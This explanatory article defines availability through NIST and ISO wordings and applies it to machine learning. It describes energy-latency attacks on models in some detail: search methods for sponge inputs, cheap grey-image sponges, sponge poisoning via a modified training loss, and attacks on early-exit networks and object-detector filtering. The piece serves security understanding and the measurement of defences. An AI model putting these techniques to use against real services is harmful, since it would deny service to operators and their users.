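# Availability as a security property of machine learning systems, and how NIST's definition applies to models

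## What does availability mean in computer security?

In computer security, availability means that authorized people can access and use information when they need it. It is one of three classical security properties. The other two are confidentiality, which means that information stays hidden from people with no right to see it, and integrity, which means that nobody improperly alters or destroys it. A hospital's patient records lose confidentiality when a thief copies them, integrity when someone changes a blood type, and availability when a surgeon cannot open them during an operation.

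Machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, need availability as much as other software does, but they can lose it in some unfamiliar ways. A crafted input can keep such a system busy for far longer than usual. A phone running one can overheat or drain its battery, and a chatbot can refuse a reasonable question or respond promptly with useless text. Whether each of these is a loss of availability or another kind of failure depends on how availability is defined, and the main definitions predate these systems.

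According to Cronin's encyclopedia entry *Availability* (2011), computer security historically put less emphasis on availability than on confidentiality and integrity, but the rise of open Internet services changed this.

### The statutory definition

The standard American definition of availability, "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information", comes from the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security (44 U.S.C. 3552). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the federal government, uses the same words. NIST's glossary entry *availability* lists seventeen of the agency's publications that do so. Many of them cite section 3542, which Congress repealed in 2014 when it enacted section 3552 with the same wording on availability.

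NIST's definition doesn't specify how fast "timely" access must be, so that depends on what the user needs the information for. Other official definitions don't set a number either. An older one in NIST's glossary requires service within "an acceptable period of time", and the French one, listed in Fraunhofer's *Availability*, a compilation of national definitions, requires it "in the desired time". "Reliable" adds that access must keep working, so a service that answers instantly on Monday and not at all on Tuesday fails this condition.

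"Access" means that the user can get to the information, which requires the network to carry the request, the server to accept it and the login to succeed. "Use" is a separate condition. The owner of a file encrypted by ransomware can still find, open and copy it but cannot read it, and so has access without use. "Timely and reliable" most naturally applies to both nouns, so information that arrives on time but becomes usable too late also fails to meet the definition.

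NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) defines a loss of availability as the "disruption of access to or use of information or an information system". Because this includes the system itself, a program that cannot run counts even when its data are intact. The definition also doesn't require an attacker. NIST describes a loss of confidentiality as unauthorized disclosure and a loss of integrity as unauthorized modification or destruction, but it doesn't say that disruption must be unauthorized. The statute is less clear on this point, because Congress defines information security as a whole as protection against unauthorized acts, including disruption.

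NIST then grades the potential impact of a loss on the organisation and on individuals:

| Impact | Expected effect | The organisation's primary functions | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Continue, noticeably less effective | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Continue, significantly less effective | Significant, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | One or more stop | Severe, including deaths or life-threatening injuries |

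On this scale, financial loss and damage to assets both rise from minor to significant to major. The scale measures the consequences of a disruption, not its length or completeness, so a short delay in an alarm can be rated high while a total outage of the canteen menu is rated low.

An organisation writes down one level for each of the three properties. For the live sensor readings in a power plant's control system, one of NIST's own examples, the result is {(confidentiality, not applicable), (integrity, high), (availability, high)}. The same system holds routine administrative data that rate low throughout, and the system as a whole takes the highest level found for each property. NIST allows "not applicable" only for confidentiality. There is information that anyone may see, such as the public pages on a web server, but in this scheme there is none whose unavailability has no cost at all.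 (For the public web pages NIST's example puts that cost at moderate.)

### International wordings and the quarrel over reliability

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly publish the ISO/IEC 27000 family of information security standards. The final draft of the 2026 edition of the family's overview, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, defines availability as the "property of being accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity". NIST's glossary includes this wording as an alternative definition and traces it to a 1989 ISO/IEC standard. Brazil and the Czech Republic have similar national definitions.

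"Accessible" and "usable" match "access" and "use" in the statute. "On demand" replaces Congress's "timely" and, taken literally, is stricter because it rules out even a wait that the user would happily accept. "Authorized entity" makes explicit who is entitled to access, so turning a stranger away at the login page is not a loss of availability. The entity may also be a program instead of a person. The definition omits "reliable". A note in an earlier edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2014), mentions reliability, alongside authenticity and accountability, as a further property that information security can involve, so ISO/IEC treats it as separate from availability.

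Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (RFC 4949), a reference work for people who write Internet standards, gives a similar definition but adds a condition. The system must be accessible, usable or operational on demand "according to performance specifications for the system". These specifications determine what counts as "timely". A payment system designed to settle overnight is available even if it takes eight hours, while a brake controller with a limit of ten milliseconds is not available if it takes fifty. However, this definition judges a system by its designer's specifications rather than its users' needs. An operator with lax specifications can meet it and still leave every user waiting, and if an operator never wrote any specifications, there is nothing to measure the system against.

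Shirey also tells authors to avoid defining availability as "timely, reliable access to data and information services for authorized users," because this mixes availability with reliability, a different property. That definition comes from a glossary of the US Committee on National Security Systems, but his objection also applies to the statute, which uses "timely" and "reliable" too.

Availability differs from reliability, which Russell and colleagues, in a 2010 passage reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *availability*, describe as the likelihood that a system performs its designed function for a specified period. A system can do well on either measure and poorly on the other. A service that drops out for one second in every hour is up 99.97% of the time, but it will never finish a two-hour job that cannot survive an interruption. A machine that runs for a year without a fault and then spends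 a month in repair was very reliable for that year, but it was available only about 92% of the time over the thirteen months.

It is less clear that a legal definition should separate them. The person who lost the two-hour job could not use the system for their purpose, and the statute is about access and use, whatever engineers call the cause. The broader wording has its own problem, because "reliable" has more than one meaning. Electropedia's *reliability* (2020), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, uses a definition from ISO/IEC 27000, the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". If Congress meant reliable in that sense, availability includes whether the results are the intended ones, which integrity normally covers. If it meant only that access continues without breaks, availability covers only delivery. The difference hardly matters for a file server, which either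 returns the file or does not, but it matters a great deal for a system that composes a new answer to every request.

### Availability as a fraction of time

In practice operators usually reduce all this to one number, the share of a period during which the service was up. A promise of 99.5% over 30 days works out as follows. Thirty days are 720 hours, and 0.5% of 720 hours is 3.6 hours, so the service may be down for 3 hours and 36 minutes in the month before the operator breaks the promise. "Five nines", or 99.999%, allows about 315 seconds of downtime in a year. (Russell and colleagues give 31.5 seconds, which is the allowance for six nines.)

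The number depends on how often the service fails and on how long each failure lasts. ISO's 2023 standard for software quality, which arc42 quotes, makes the same division: faultlessness governs the frequency of failures, while fault tolerance and recoverability govern the downtime after each one. As a formula,

availability = mean running time before a failure ÷ (mean running time before a failure + mean time to recover).

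A service that runs for 199 hours on average and then needs one hour to recover has an availability of 199/200, or 99.5%. An operator can raise that figure by making failures rarer or recovery quicker, but the figure doesn't show which changed. The difference may matter to users. Shirey describes a "flexible tolerance for delay", under which brief outages do no harm to a mission but long ones may. For such a mission, 216 one-minute outages are much better than a single outage of 3.6 hours, though the total downtime is the same. The figure also depends on what is counted. A Dutch cybersecurity dictionary in Fraunhofer's compilation excludes planned maintenance.

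A bigger problem is that the fraction counts every moment as either "up" or "down". Suppose a monitoring program sends a test request every minute and records "up" whenever it gets a reply. If replies that used to take one second now take forty, the record still shows 100%. Russell and colleagues, who include delays, congestion and loading in availability, would count the slowdown against the service. The record also shows 100% if the server replies promptly to every request with an empty page. Writers on dependable computing avoid that result by defining availability as readiness for *correct* service, as O'Reilly's *Dependability, Security, and Their Attributes* does.

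Uptime measurements can account for slow service more easily than useless service. An operator can count a minute as "up" only if replies arrived within, say, two seconds, which in effect adds Shirey's performance specification to the measurement. Detecting useless service is harder because the monitoring program has to check the content of each reply. It can easily check a web page for a known heading, but for an open question in ordinary language there may be no fixed text to compare the reply with.

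### Denial of service by volume and by complexity

Denial of service is an attack on availability in which the attacker takes away the capacity that legitimate users need. One entry in NIST's glossary lists resources that an attacker can use up, including network bandwidth, memory, processor time and electrical power.

In the familiar kind of denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends more traffic than the network link or the server can handle, often from thousands of hijacked machines, and legitimate requests queue behind it or get lost. The attacker needs a lot of bandwidth to do a lot of damage. Each request may look ordinary, but the defender can see the flood and start to block or limit its sources.

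The other form exploits algorithmic complexity, which is how the work a program does grows with its input. Many programs that are fast on typical inputs are extremely slow on rare ones. An attacker can send those rare inputs on purpose, and one small message is sometimes enough to make the program unavailable.

Hash tables are a standard example. A hash table stores items in numbered slots, and a formula called a hash function computes the slot from the item's name. Names normally scatter evenly, so finding or adding an item takes a step or two. An attacker who knows the formula can choose names that all fall in the same slot. The program then has to compare each new name with every name already there. For 100,000 names, that takes 100,000 × 99,999 ÷ 2, or about 5 billion comparisons, while ordinary names would take about 100,000 steps. At ten characters a name, the attacker has to send only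 about one megabyte. The usual remedy is to mix a secret random number into the formula so that outsiders cannot predict which names will share a slot.

Regular expressions, the patterns programs use to check whether text has the right form, can fail more abruptly. Some patterns contain a repetition inside another repetition, and many matching programs test such a pattern by trying one way of dividing up the text after another. A run of *n* identical letters can be divided into consecutive groups in 2^(*n*−1) ways. If a stray character at the end rules out any match, the program may try all of them before it stops. Thirty letters give about 537 million ways, and each further letter doubles the number. Matching programs that do not backtrack avoid this growth, but they cannot support some features of the pattern language.

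In both examples the program would return the correct result if anyone waited long enough, so integrity is intact and the only harm is the delay. Defences that count requests also help little, because a single request may be enough to cause the delay.

### Models, inference, tokens and accelerators

A trained model is a large mathematical function. A computer has adjusted its internal numbers, called parameters, over many examples until the outputs fit. Running the model on a new input is called inference, and this is the service users want to have available. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They typically write one token at a time, and each requires another round of computation. An accelerator is a chip, most often a graphics processor (GPU), that does the multiplications this requires in parallel. Accelerators are expensive, so providers usually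 share them among many users, and one person's heavy request can slow down everyone else's.

Models differ in how much their computation depends on the input. A simple image classifier does nearly the same arithmetic for every picture of a given size. A language model may answer a ten-word question with one token or several thousand, so the length of a request is a poor guide to how much computation it will need. This resembles algorithmic complexity, except that the requests needing the most computation are often legitimate, since some short questions need long answers. The statutory phrase also fits models less neatly than stored data. A file exists before anyone asks for it, but a model produces its answer during the request, so it is somewhat unclear what "information" users should have access to. For AI systems, NIST instead refers to timely and reliable access to a system's outputs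 or functionality.

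## How can an input slow a model down without changing its answer?

Some techniques for reducing a model's computation save more on some inputs than on others. For example, some chips skip multiplications by zero, some networks stop early on easy pictures, and object detectors finish sooner when they have fewer candidate objects to sort through. An input that prevents such a saving makes the model do more work, and the answer can stay the same. A simple image classifier without these savings seems a poor target for an attack on speed, because its workload barely changes from one picture to the next.

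In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced attacks of this kind on neural networks and named them energy-latency attacks. The inputs are called sponge examples because they soak up energy. A survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, compares these attacks with older ones on hash tables and regular expressions. With a neural network, though, the attacker usually cannot work out an input that needs a lot of computation by reading the program, and has to search for one.

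### Hardware that skips zeros

A neural network passes numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the activations by its parameters and adds up the results. Many image models then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. The next layer therefore receives many zeros, and multiplying by them contributes nothing to the answer. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites a measurement that, on average, 44% of a network's operations are wasted on zeros.

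Some specialised accelerators skip multiplications by zero activations. The share of activations that are zero, called activation sparsity, varies from picture to picture, so an attacker can try to find a picture that produces very few zeros.

The most an attacker can do is cancel the saving from skipped multiplications. Suppose a chip normally skips 60 of every 100 multiplications because they involve zeros, and performs the other 40. The worst possible input produces no zeros, so the chip performs all 100, which is 2.5 times as many as usual. In general, if the chip normally skips a share *s* of its multiplications, an input can increase the number it performs by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). For the 44% that Cinà and colleagues cite, that factor is about 1.8.

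The effect on total energy or time is smaller still, because a chip also does work that has nothing to do with zeros. If multiplications account for half of the ordinary energy or time, the worst case in the example is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.5, or 1.75 times the ordinary total. Overheating may separately slow the chip further. On a chip that never skips zeros, the factor is 1. Gu and colleagues note that standard software for graphics processors generally doesn't skip arbitrary zeros, so the factor is also 1 for most ordinary use of these processors. Some graphics processors speed up models in which two of every four parameters are zero, but an input can't undo that speedup because the parameters are fixed before any input arrives.

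### How Shumailov and colleagues searched for sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues used two kinds of search, one of them genetic. The genetic search starts with a pool of random inputs and runs the model on each. It keeps the tenth that require the most computation, combines pairs of them into new inputs, makes small random changes and repeats. To combine two images, it takes each pixel from one parent or the other at random. To combine two texts, it joins the left part of one to the right part of the other. An attacker with a copy of the model can estimate how much computation each input requires by counting operations. Without a copy, the attacker can measure energy or response time instead, so a search against a remote service requires little more than timing the responses to many queries.

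The gradient search needs the model's parameters. It uses calculus to find out how a small change to each pixel would alter the activations, and adjusts the picture to minimise

−Σ ‖*a*ₗ‖₂,

where *a*ₗ is the list of activations in layer *l* and ‖*a*ₗ‖₂ is its length as a vector, the square root of the sum of squares. Because of the minus sign, minimising this expression makes the activations larger, and the hope is that fewer of them will be zero. Shumailov and colleagues used this search only on images, because text changes in whole characters and not in tiny steps.

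Neither search has a term in its objective for preserving the model's answer, and both start from random inputs, so there is no original answer to preserve. The original work did not require sponge examples to leave the prediction unchanged, though later papers often describe them that way.

The results differ enormously between tasks. People often quote the paper's two largest figures, about 30 times and 6,000 times, without saying that both come from translation:

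| Task | Where measured | Increase in energy | Increase in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | Simulated zero-skipping chip | 1–3% | Not simulated |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical, 15 characters | Graphics processor | 1.1 times | None |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to, 50 characters | Graphics processor | 27 times | 21 times |
| Translating English to French, 15 characters | Graphics processor | 4.3 times | 3.9 times |
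| Translating English to German, 15 characters | Graphics processor | 31 times | 26 times |
| Microsoft Azure's translator, 50 characters | Live service | Not measured | Up to 6,000 times |

All the multiples compare sponge examples with natural text of the same length. The Azure figure compares the slowest response during the attack, about 6 seconds, with an average of 1 millisecond for ordinary text, so it is a best case for the attacker. The attackers knew nothing about the service's internal design.

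The language models slowed down because they had to process more tokens, which has little to do with zeros. Unusual strings break into more tokens than ordinary words do, and a translator can keep writing for much longer than the input justifies. Azure returned thousands of characters for a 50-character input. These inputs changed the answer as well as delaying it, so they belong with the exhaustion of tokens and memory.

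For images, this ceiling kept the effect small. On ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the simulated chip used 51.7 millijoules for an average photograph and 53.4 for a sponge example from the gradient search, a rise of 3%. Skipping zeros saved only about 13% of the energy on ordinary photographs, so even a sponge example that prevented all skipping could not have added more than 15%. Shumailov and colleagues also found the differences too small to observe reliably on real graphics processors. For plain image classifiers, the original attack is more a demonstration that energy use can vary with the input than a serious way to deny service.

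Ordinary photographs differ in how much computation they require. In ResNet-18, pictures of greenhouses and howler monkeys produced the fewest zeros, while wings and spotlights produced the most. An attacker could therefore send natural pictures from the categories that produce the fewest zeros, since these need the most computation. Random noise doesn't work for images because it takes less computation than a photograph, although random strings of text take more than real sentences.

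### Plain images work nearly as well

Müller and Quiring (2024) noticed in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* that the sponge images from both searches consisted mostly of flat patches of colour. They worked out why such images produce so few zero activations.

The explanation involves the steps just before each ReLU. A convolutional layer compares small regions of the image with patterns it learned in training, such as edges, and gives a strong positive or negative response where it finds a match or its opposite. A flat surface contains no edges, so the responses all lie close to zero. Next comes batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts the responses by amounts fixed in training. A response stays positive after this step if it was above the threshold

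θ = μ − β√(*v* + ε) ÷ γ,

where μ and *v* are the mean and variance of the responses during training, β and γ are the learned shift and scale, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the threshold is −0.2. A detailed photograph might produce responses spread between −3 and 3, and the ReLU turns nearly half of them into zeros. A flat image might produce responses between −0.1 and 0.1, which are all above the threshold, so none becomes zero. With a threshold of 0.2, every response from the flat image would become zero, but Müller and Quiring found that negative thresholds are more common in networks such as ResNet.

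This suggested a much faster attack. They filled images with a single shade of grey plus very faint noise and compared them with sponge examples from the two searches on seven classifiers. They measured density, the share of activations that remain non-zero after the ReLUs. On ResNet-18, the density was 0.59 for ordinary photographs, 0.67 for sponge examples from either search and 0.71 for the grey images. The grey images had a higher density than the sponge examples from both searches on three of the seven classifiers, came within 0.005 of the better search on another three, and fell 0.026 short of it on DenseNet-201. Each sponge example took between 23 and 136 minutes to make, while a grey image took almost no time.

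A defender could easily spot the same picture arriving repeatedly, so the faint noise makes each image slightly different. Müller and Quiring also tried choosing the densest photographs from an existing collection. These were somewhat less effective against most of the classifiers, but they look like normal traffic, which may matter more to an attacker.

Müller and Quiring found that plain images match optimised ones in density, but they did not measure energy or time, so their comparison does not show that either does much harm. If the optimised images increase energy use by only a few per cent, the plain ones presumably do too. But an attack with plain images takes less skill, because anyone can produce a grey rectangle. A camera that is underwater or pointed at an empty sky will produce something similar without any attacker.

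### Spiking networks have more to lose

The ceiling rises as a network becomes sparser. In spiking neural networks, an extreme case, artificial neurons send each other brief pulses, or spikes, instead of continuous numbers. Each neuron accumulates the spikes it receives and sends one only when the total crosses a threshold. On chips designed for these networks, a neuron uses almost no energy when it isn't spiking. If a network normally produces one in twenty of the spikes it could, the theoretical ceiling is a factor of 20.

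Raptis and Stratigopoulos (*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, 2026) attacked three spiking neural networks, which recognise handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures. A successful input had to leave the predicted class unchanged, which Shumailov and colleagues had not made part of their goal. It also had to cause many more spikes without much changing the time the network took to decide. They measured the work in synaptic operations, counting one for each connection that a spike travels along.

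Computing a separate attack for each input increased the work by 1.5 to 2.6 times and left the prediction unchanged for at least 98% of the inputs. The increase is well above the few per cent for ordinary image classifiers, but far below the theoretical maximum. The attack is impractical on a live device because the attacker would have to run a long calculation between the sensor and the network for every input.

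Raptis and Stratigopoulos's other attack uses one fixed pattern for all inputs. The attacker computes it in about a minute, and it then flips the same points in every recording from "no event" to "event" or the reverse. A compromised camera driver could add such a pattern, and they suggest that a fixed light in the camera's view could too. This attack increased the model's work by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24. They still consider it the more realistic threat because, once the pattern is computed, continuing the attack takes no further effort.

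Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's parameters. Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated the extra energy by multiplying the number of operations by the published energy use of one operation on Intel's Loihi chip. Their estimates ranged from 14 microjoules to about 13 millijoules per input. Since the decision arrives on time, the user would notice only that the battery runs down sooner.

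### Networks that stop early

A deep network normally runs all its layers on every picture, although it could classify many pictures correctly after the first few. A multi-exit network has extra classifiers, called exits, between some of its layers. Each exit produces an answer and a confidence score. If the score is above a set threshold, the network returns that answer and skips the remaining layers.

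For example, a network might have ten blocks that need equal computation, with exits after the second and fifth. If 70% of pictures leave at the first exit, 20% at the second and 10% go all the way through, the average picture uses 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.4 blocks. An attacker's picture that takes neither exit uses all ten, which is 2.9 times the average and five times what an easy picture uses. As with the zeros, the largest possible slowdown depends on how much computation the optimisation normally saves.

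Hong, Kaya and colleagues published an attack called DeepSloth in 2021. According to Raptis and Stratigopoulos, it adds a small disturbance to the picture to keep the confidence at the intermediate exits below the threshold, so the network has to run every layer. The same disturbance can work for many different pictures.

An attacker can delay the answer without changing it because the delay only requires lowering the network's confidence, not pushing another label into first place. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the network would normally recognise a bus at the first exit with confidence 0.97. If the disturbance lowers this to 0.6, "bus" may still be the most likely label at every exit, but the network runs to the end before returning it.

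This attack doesn't depend on special hardware, because running fewer layers saves time on any chip. An attacked input may take more computation than it would in an ordinary network of the same depth, since the network also evaluates each exit it doesn't take. Gu and colleagues list several other designs that adjust how much computation they do as they run, including image models that discard unimportant parts of a picture and mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of the input to a few specialised sub-networks. They treat every such adjustment as a possible target.

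### Object detectors and their candidate boxes

An object detector has to say where things are as well as what they are. It draws boxes around possible objects and usually proposes many overlapping boxes for each one. A filtering step called non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates:

1. Take the box with the highest confidence and keep it.
2. Compare it with every other remaining box, and delete those that overlap it by more than a set amount.
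3. Repeat with the next most confident box that is left.

If most boxes are duplicates, the list shrinks quickly. If few overlap enough to be deleted, the program has to compare almost every box with every other. For *n* boxes, that takes up to *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and almost 50 million for 10,000.

Phantom Sponges, an attack by Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2023), exploits this step. According to Raptis and Stratigopoulos, the attackers first tried and failed to increase the neural network's computation by using the approach of Shumailov and colleagues on YOLO, a popular family of detectors. They then designed a single disturbance that makes the detector produce many extra boxes for any picture. The network needs about as much computation as before, but the filter that runs after it takes longer. Overload, a later attack on detectors that run on small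 devices, targets the same step.

The maximum slowdown can be much larger here than for zeros or early exits, but real detectors often don't reach it. Gu and colleagues point out that the running time also depends on the confidence a box needs to enter the filter, whether the program filters each type of object separately, and how many comparisons the hardware makes at once. Many programs also pass only the most confident boxes to the filter. With a limit of 1,000 boxes, for example, the filter makes at most 499,500 comparisons, however many boxes the attacker creates.

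It is also less clear that the answer stays the same. The detector may still find every real pedestrian, but its output also includes any false boxes that survive the filter, and a car that brakes for them has an integrity problem as well as a delay. An attack that only caused delay would need boxes that take up the filter's time and are then deleted, which is difficult because the boxes that take the most time are the ones the filter doesn't delete early.

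### Training the slowdown into the model

All the attacks described so far need someone to tamper with the input or choose it. Cinà and colleagues moved the attack to training, using a method they call sponge poisoning, which makes the finished model use more computation on everybody's ordinary inputs.

Training normally adjusts a model's parameters *w* to minimise a loss *L*, which measures its mistakes on the training data. The attacker subtracts a second term:

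minimise Σ *L*(*x*, *y*, *w*) − λ Σ *E*(*x*, *w*).

The first sum covers all the training examples *x* and their correct labels *y*, so the model still learns its task. The second covers only the examples whose updates the attacker controls. *E* is an estimate of the number of non-zero activations, and λ sets how much accuracy the attacker is willing to risk to increase energy use.

The choice of *E* mattered a great deal. Cinà and colleagues first tried the vector length that Shumailov and colleagues had used. But doubling an activation from 10 to 20 increases the length without making a zero-skipping chip use more energy, because the activation was already non-zero. The attack mostly made the model less accurate. In one test on photographs of celebrities' faces, accuracy fell from 77% to 19% and energy use fell by a quarter, the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

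They therefore replaced it with the sum, over every activation φ in the network, of

φ² ÷ (φ² + σ),

where σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0 adds 0 to the sum, an activation of 0.1 adds 0.99 and an activation of 10 adds almost exactly 1. The sum is thus close to a count of the non-zero activations, and the attacker gains almost nothing by making them large. Training can keep the activations small, which is good for accuracy, while almost none of them are zero.

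Cinà and colleagues tested sponge poisoning with two network designs on three image datasets, using the chip simulator that Shumailov and colleagues had built. At the stronger settings, energy use rose to between 1.22 and 1.57 times the clean model's, and accuracy never fell by more than 2.4 percentage points. The largest increase came from VGG16, the larger network, on celebrity photographs. Skipping zeros had cut the clean model's energy use to 63% of what it would otherwise have been, so an attack could multiply it by at most 1 ÷ 0.63, or about 1.6. The poisoned model used 98%, which means that skipping zeros saved almost nothing. Sponge poisoning comes much closer to this limit than sponge images do, because the attacker can adjust every layer directly, whereas an image has less influence on deeper layers.

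The attacker needs to control only a small part of the training, since altering 5% of the updates worked about as well as altering 15%. But the attacker has to alter the updates, and cannot simply add odd pictures to the training data. Cinà and colleagues consider two situations. In one, the owner pays an outside company to train the model and checks only its accuracy on delivery. In the other, many participants train a model together and some are malicious. Their experiments imitate the second case by altering some of the updates in a single training run. They leave to future work attacks through the data alone and models that need extra computation only when a hidden trigger appears.

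These arrangements exist in practice, but they limit how far the results apply. The model must also run on hardware that skips zeros, and all the energy figures are simulated. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) adds that the work didn't address devices with tight limits on energy and time, where training differs from that in the cloud.

An owner who discovers the problem can reverse the sign of the second term and train the model to use fewer activations. On the celebrity photographs, this brought VGG16 down to 56%, below the clean model. On traffic signs, it brought VGG16 only from 96% to 91% and reduced accuracy by almost three points. The repair also takes about as much computation as training a new model, so it doesn't much help an owner who outsourced the training because they couldn't afford it.

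### Why accuracy monitoring misses the slowdown

Many operators detect problems by watching a model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. Accuracy is the same whether each answer takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds, so an attack that only slows the model down doesn't affect it. Gu and colleagues make the same point about other measures of quality, such as the share of real objects that a detector finds.

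Sometimes the attacked model is even more accurate than the clean one. In the test on celebrity photographs, the poisoned VGG16 was right 79.7% of the time and the clean one 77.1%, so a customer comparing them on accuracy alone would have chosen the poisoned one. Confidence scores are not a reliable warning either. Shumailov and colleagues report that Azure's translator assigned a confidence above 0.9 to its answers to sponge examples.

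Measuring response times helps detect these attacks, provided the operator looks at the slowest requests as well as the average. If one request in a hundred takes 30 times as long as usual, the average rises by only 29%, which the operator could mistake for the effect of heavy traffic. To detect the attacks on spiking networks, the operator would have to measure energy use, because those attacks don't change response times.

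It is also hard to say how much energy a model should use. Skipping zeros cut the energy use of the clean models that Cinà and colleagues trained to between 63% and 77% of the full amount, depending on the network and the pictures. A customer who receives a model at 75% would have to train a clean version to find out whether the model is normal or was poisoned and would otherwise have run at 65%. An attacker who knows the customer's energy limit can also choose λ so that the model stays just below it.

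## When is a slow model an unavailable one?

A slow model is unavailable, in the statutory sense, when its answers come too late to use. Testing whether a model is "timely" therefore requires knowing its deadline and how close the system normally runs to it, as well as the size of the slowdown. A model that normally answers in one millisecond can become twenty times slower before anyone notices, but one that normally finishes just before its deadline may miss it after slowing down by a tenth.

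Studies of energy-latency attacks often report only the slowdown. Gu and colleagues criticize earlier surveys for this too, including *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025), which compares attacks by how much they increase the energy or time needed to run the model.

### Measuring the slowdown

The amplification factor is the cost of an attacked input divided by the cost of a comparable ordinary one. The cost can be time, energy or an amount of work, such as the number of boxes an object detector has to sort through. Gu and colleagues define it as

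amplification factor = *M*(attacked input) ÷ median of *M* over matched ordinary inputs,

where *M* is the chosen cost. The median protects the result from a single ordinary input that happens to be very cheap or very expensive. If the attacker made the input by altering an ordinary one, the cost of the unaltered original goes in the denominator instead.

Matched inputs are of the same kind and length, and run on the same model and hardware with the same settings and load. But the matching must not use anything that the attack changes. Suppose an attack makes a language model answer a short question with 5,000 tokens instead of 50. The attack's factor is about 100 when compared with other short questions, but only about 1 when compared with ordinary requests that also produced 5,000 tokens, which hides the attack.

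A slowdown factor can also be large because the normal response time is very short. In one test of DeepSloth, the attack on networks that stop early, the first part of the network ran on a small device and the rest in the cloud. The attack sent nearly every picture to the cloud, which raised the average response time to about 11 milliseconds on both image collections. The normal averages were 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds, so the slowdown factor was about 22 for one collection and 1.5 for the other, although the user's wait was about the same.

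### Measuring lateness

Engineers who build real-time systems, such as brake controllers, start from the deadline and calculate two quantities for each job:

slack = deadline − completion time

tardiness = completion time − deadline if the job is late, and 0 if it isn't.

For example, here are five camera frames, each with a deadline of 30 milliseconds after it arrives:

| Completion time | Slack | Tardiness |
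|---|---|---|
| 15 ms | 15 ms | 0 |
| 22 ms | 8 ms | 0 |
| 28 ms | 2 ms | 0 |
| 34 ms | −4 ms | 4 ms |
| 41 ms | −11 ms | 11 ms |

The deadline-miss rate is the share of jobs that finish late, which here is two out of five, or 40%. The average completion time, 28 milliseconds, is within the deadline.

Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the increase in the miss rate in percentage points, because ratios can mislead. A well-designed system almost never misses a deadline. If its miss rate rises from 0.01% to 1%, that is a hundredfold increase, but 99 frames in 100 still arrive on time. If the rate rises from zero to 100%, the ratio is undefined.

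They also recommend recording the longest run of consecutive misses. A camera that takes 30 frames a second can lose ten frames spread over a minute without much harm, but if it loses ten in a row, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 4.6 metres without new information.

For a service with many users, the usual measure is tail latency, the response time of the slowest requests. A 99th percentile of two seconds means that 99% of requests finish within two seconds. The measurement should exclude the attacker's own requests, since its purpose is to show how long everybody else waits.

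Goodput is the number of useful requests completed per unit of time. A server that sends 100 replies a second has a throughput of 100. If 25 of those replies go to an attacker and another 15 arrive after the user has given up, its goodput is 60. Throughput can therefore stay constant, or even rise, while legitimate users lose the service.

### How a slow stage affects the whole system

A model is usually one step in a longer process. A car's camera software, for example, has to prepare the image, detect objects, remove duplicate detections and track the objects from frame to frame before other software can determine whether to brake. An attack often slows only one of these stages.

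Suppose the stages run one after another, and the attacked stage normally takes a share *f* of the total time. If it becomes *k* times slower, the total time is multiplied by

1 + *f*(*k* − 1).

How much an attack slows one stage doesn't by itself determine whether the system misses its deadline, because the effect also depends on that stage's share of the total time. For example, suppose a system normally needs 15 milliseconds and has a deadline of 30, and an attack makes one stage ten times slower. If that stage accounts for 5% of the ordinary time, the total becomes 15 × (1 + 0.05 × 9), or about 22 milliseconds, and the system still meets its deadline. If it accounts for 20%, the same amplification factor brings the total to 15 × (1 + 0.2 × 9), or 42 milliseconds, and the system misses it.

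The formula can also be turned around to find the slowdown an attacker needs. If the ordinary total is *T* and the deadline is *D*, the system is late only if

*k* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1) ÷ *f*.

In the example, *D*/*T* is 2, so to miss the deadline the stage has to become more than 21 times slower if its share is 5%, but only more than 6 times slower if its share is 20%. Neither the share nor the deadline is a property of the model under attack. Gu and colleagues base their account of when a slow model makes a system fail on this point, and list six conditions that decide it.

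How much an attack on one stage delays the whole job depends first on that stage's share of the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when the job finishes. A stage that runs alongside this chain on another chip may slow down a lot without delaying the job. SlowTrack, an attack on the camera software of self-driving cars, made the tracking stage 453.8 times slower on average but the whole camera pipeline only 28.4 times slower. These figures imply that tracking normally took about 6% of the pipeline's time. An attacker may also be able to choose which path inputs take. AESOP, an attack on systems that chain several models together, steered inputs along the route that required the most computation, which multiplied the number of arithmetic operations by 2,407. Attacking only the most vulnerable model multiplied the number by 117.

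The attack must also be able to use up the system's slack. Every attack is limited in how much it can slow the system, for example by the number of boxes a detector can propose or the longest answer a language model may write. If the slowdown at that limit is below the threshold in the formula, a better attack will not make the system late.

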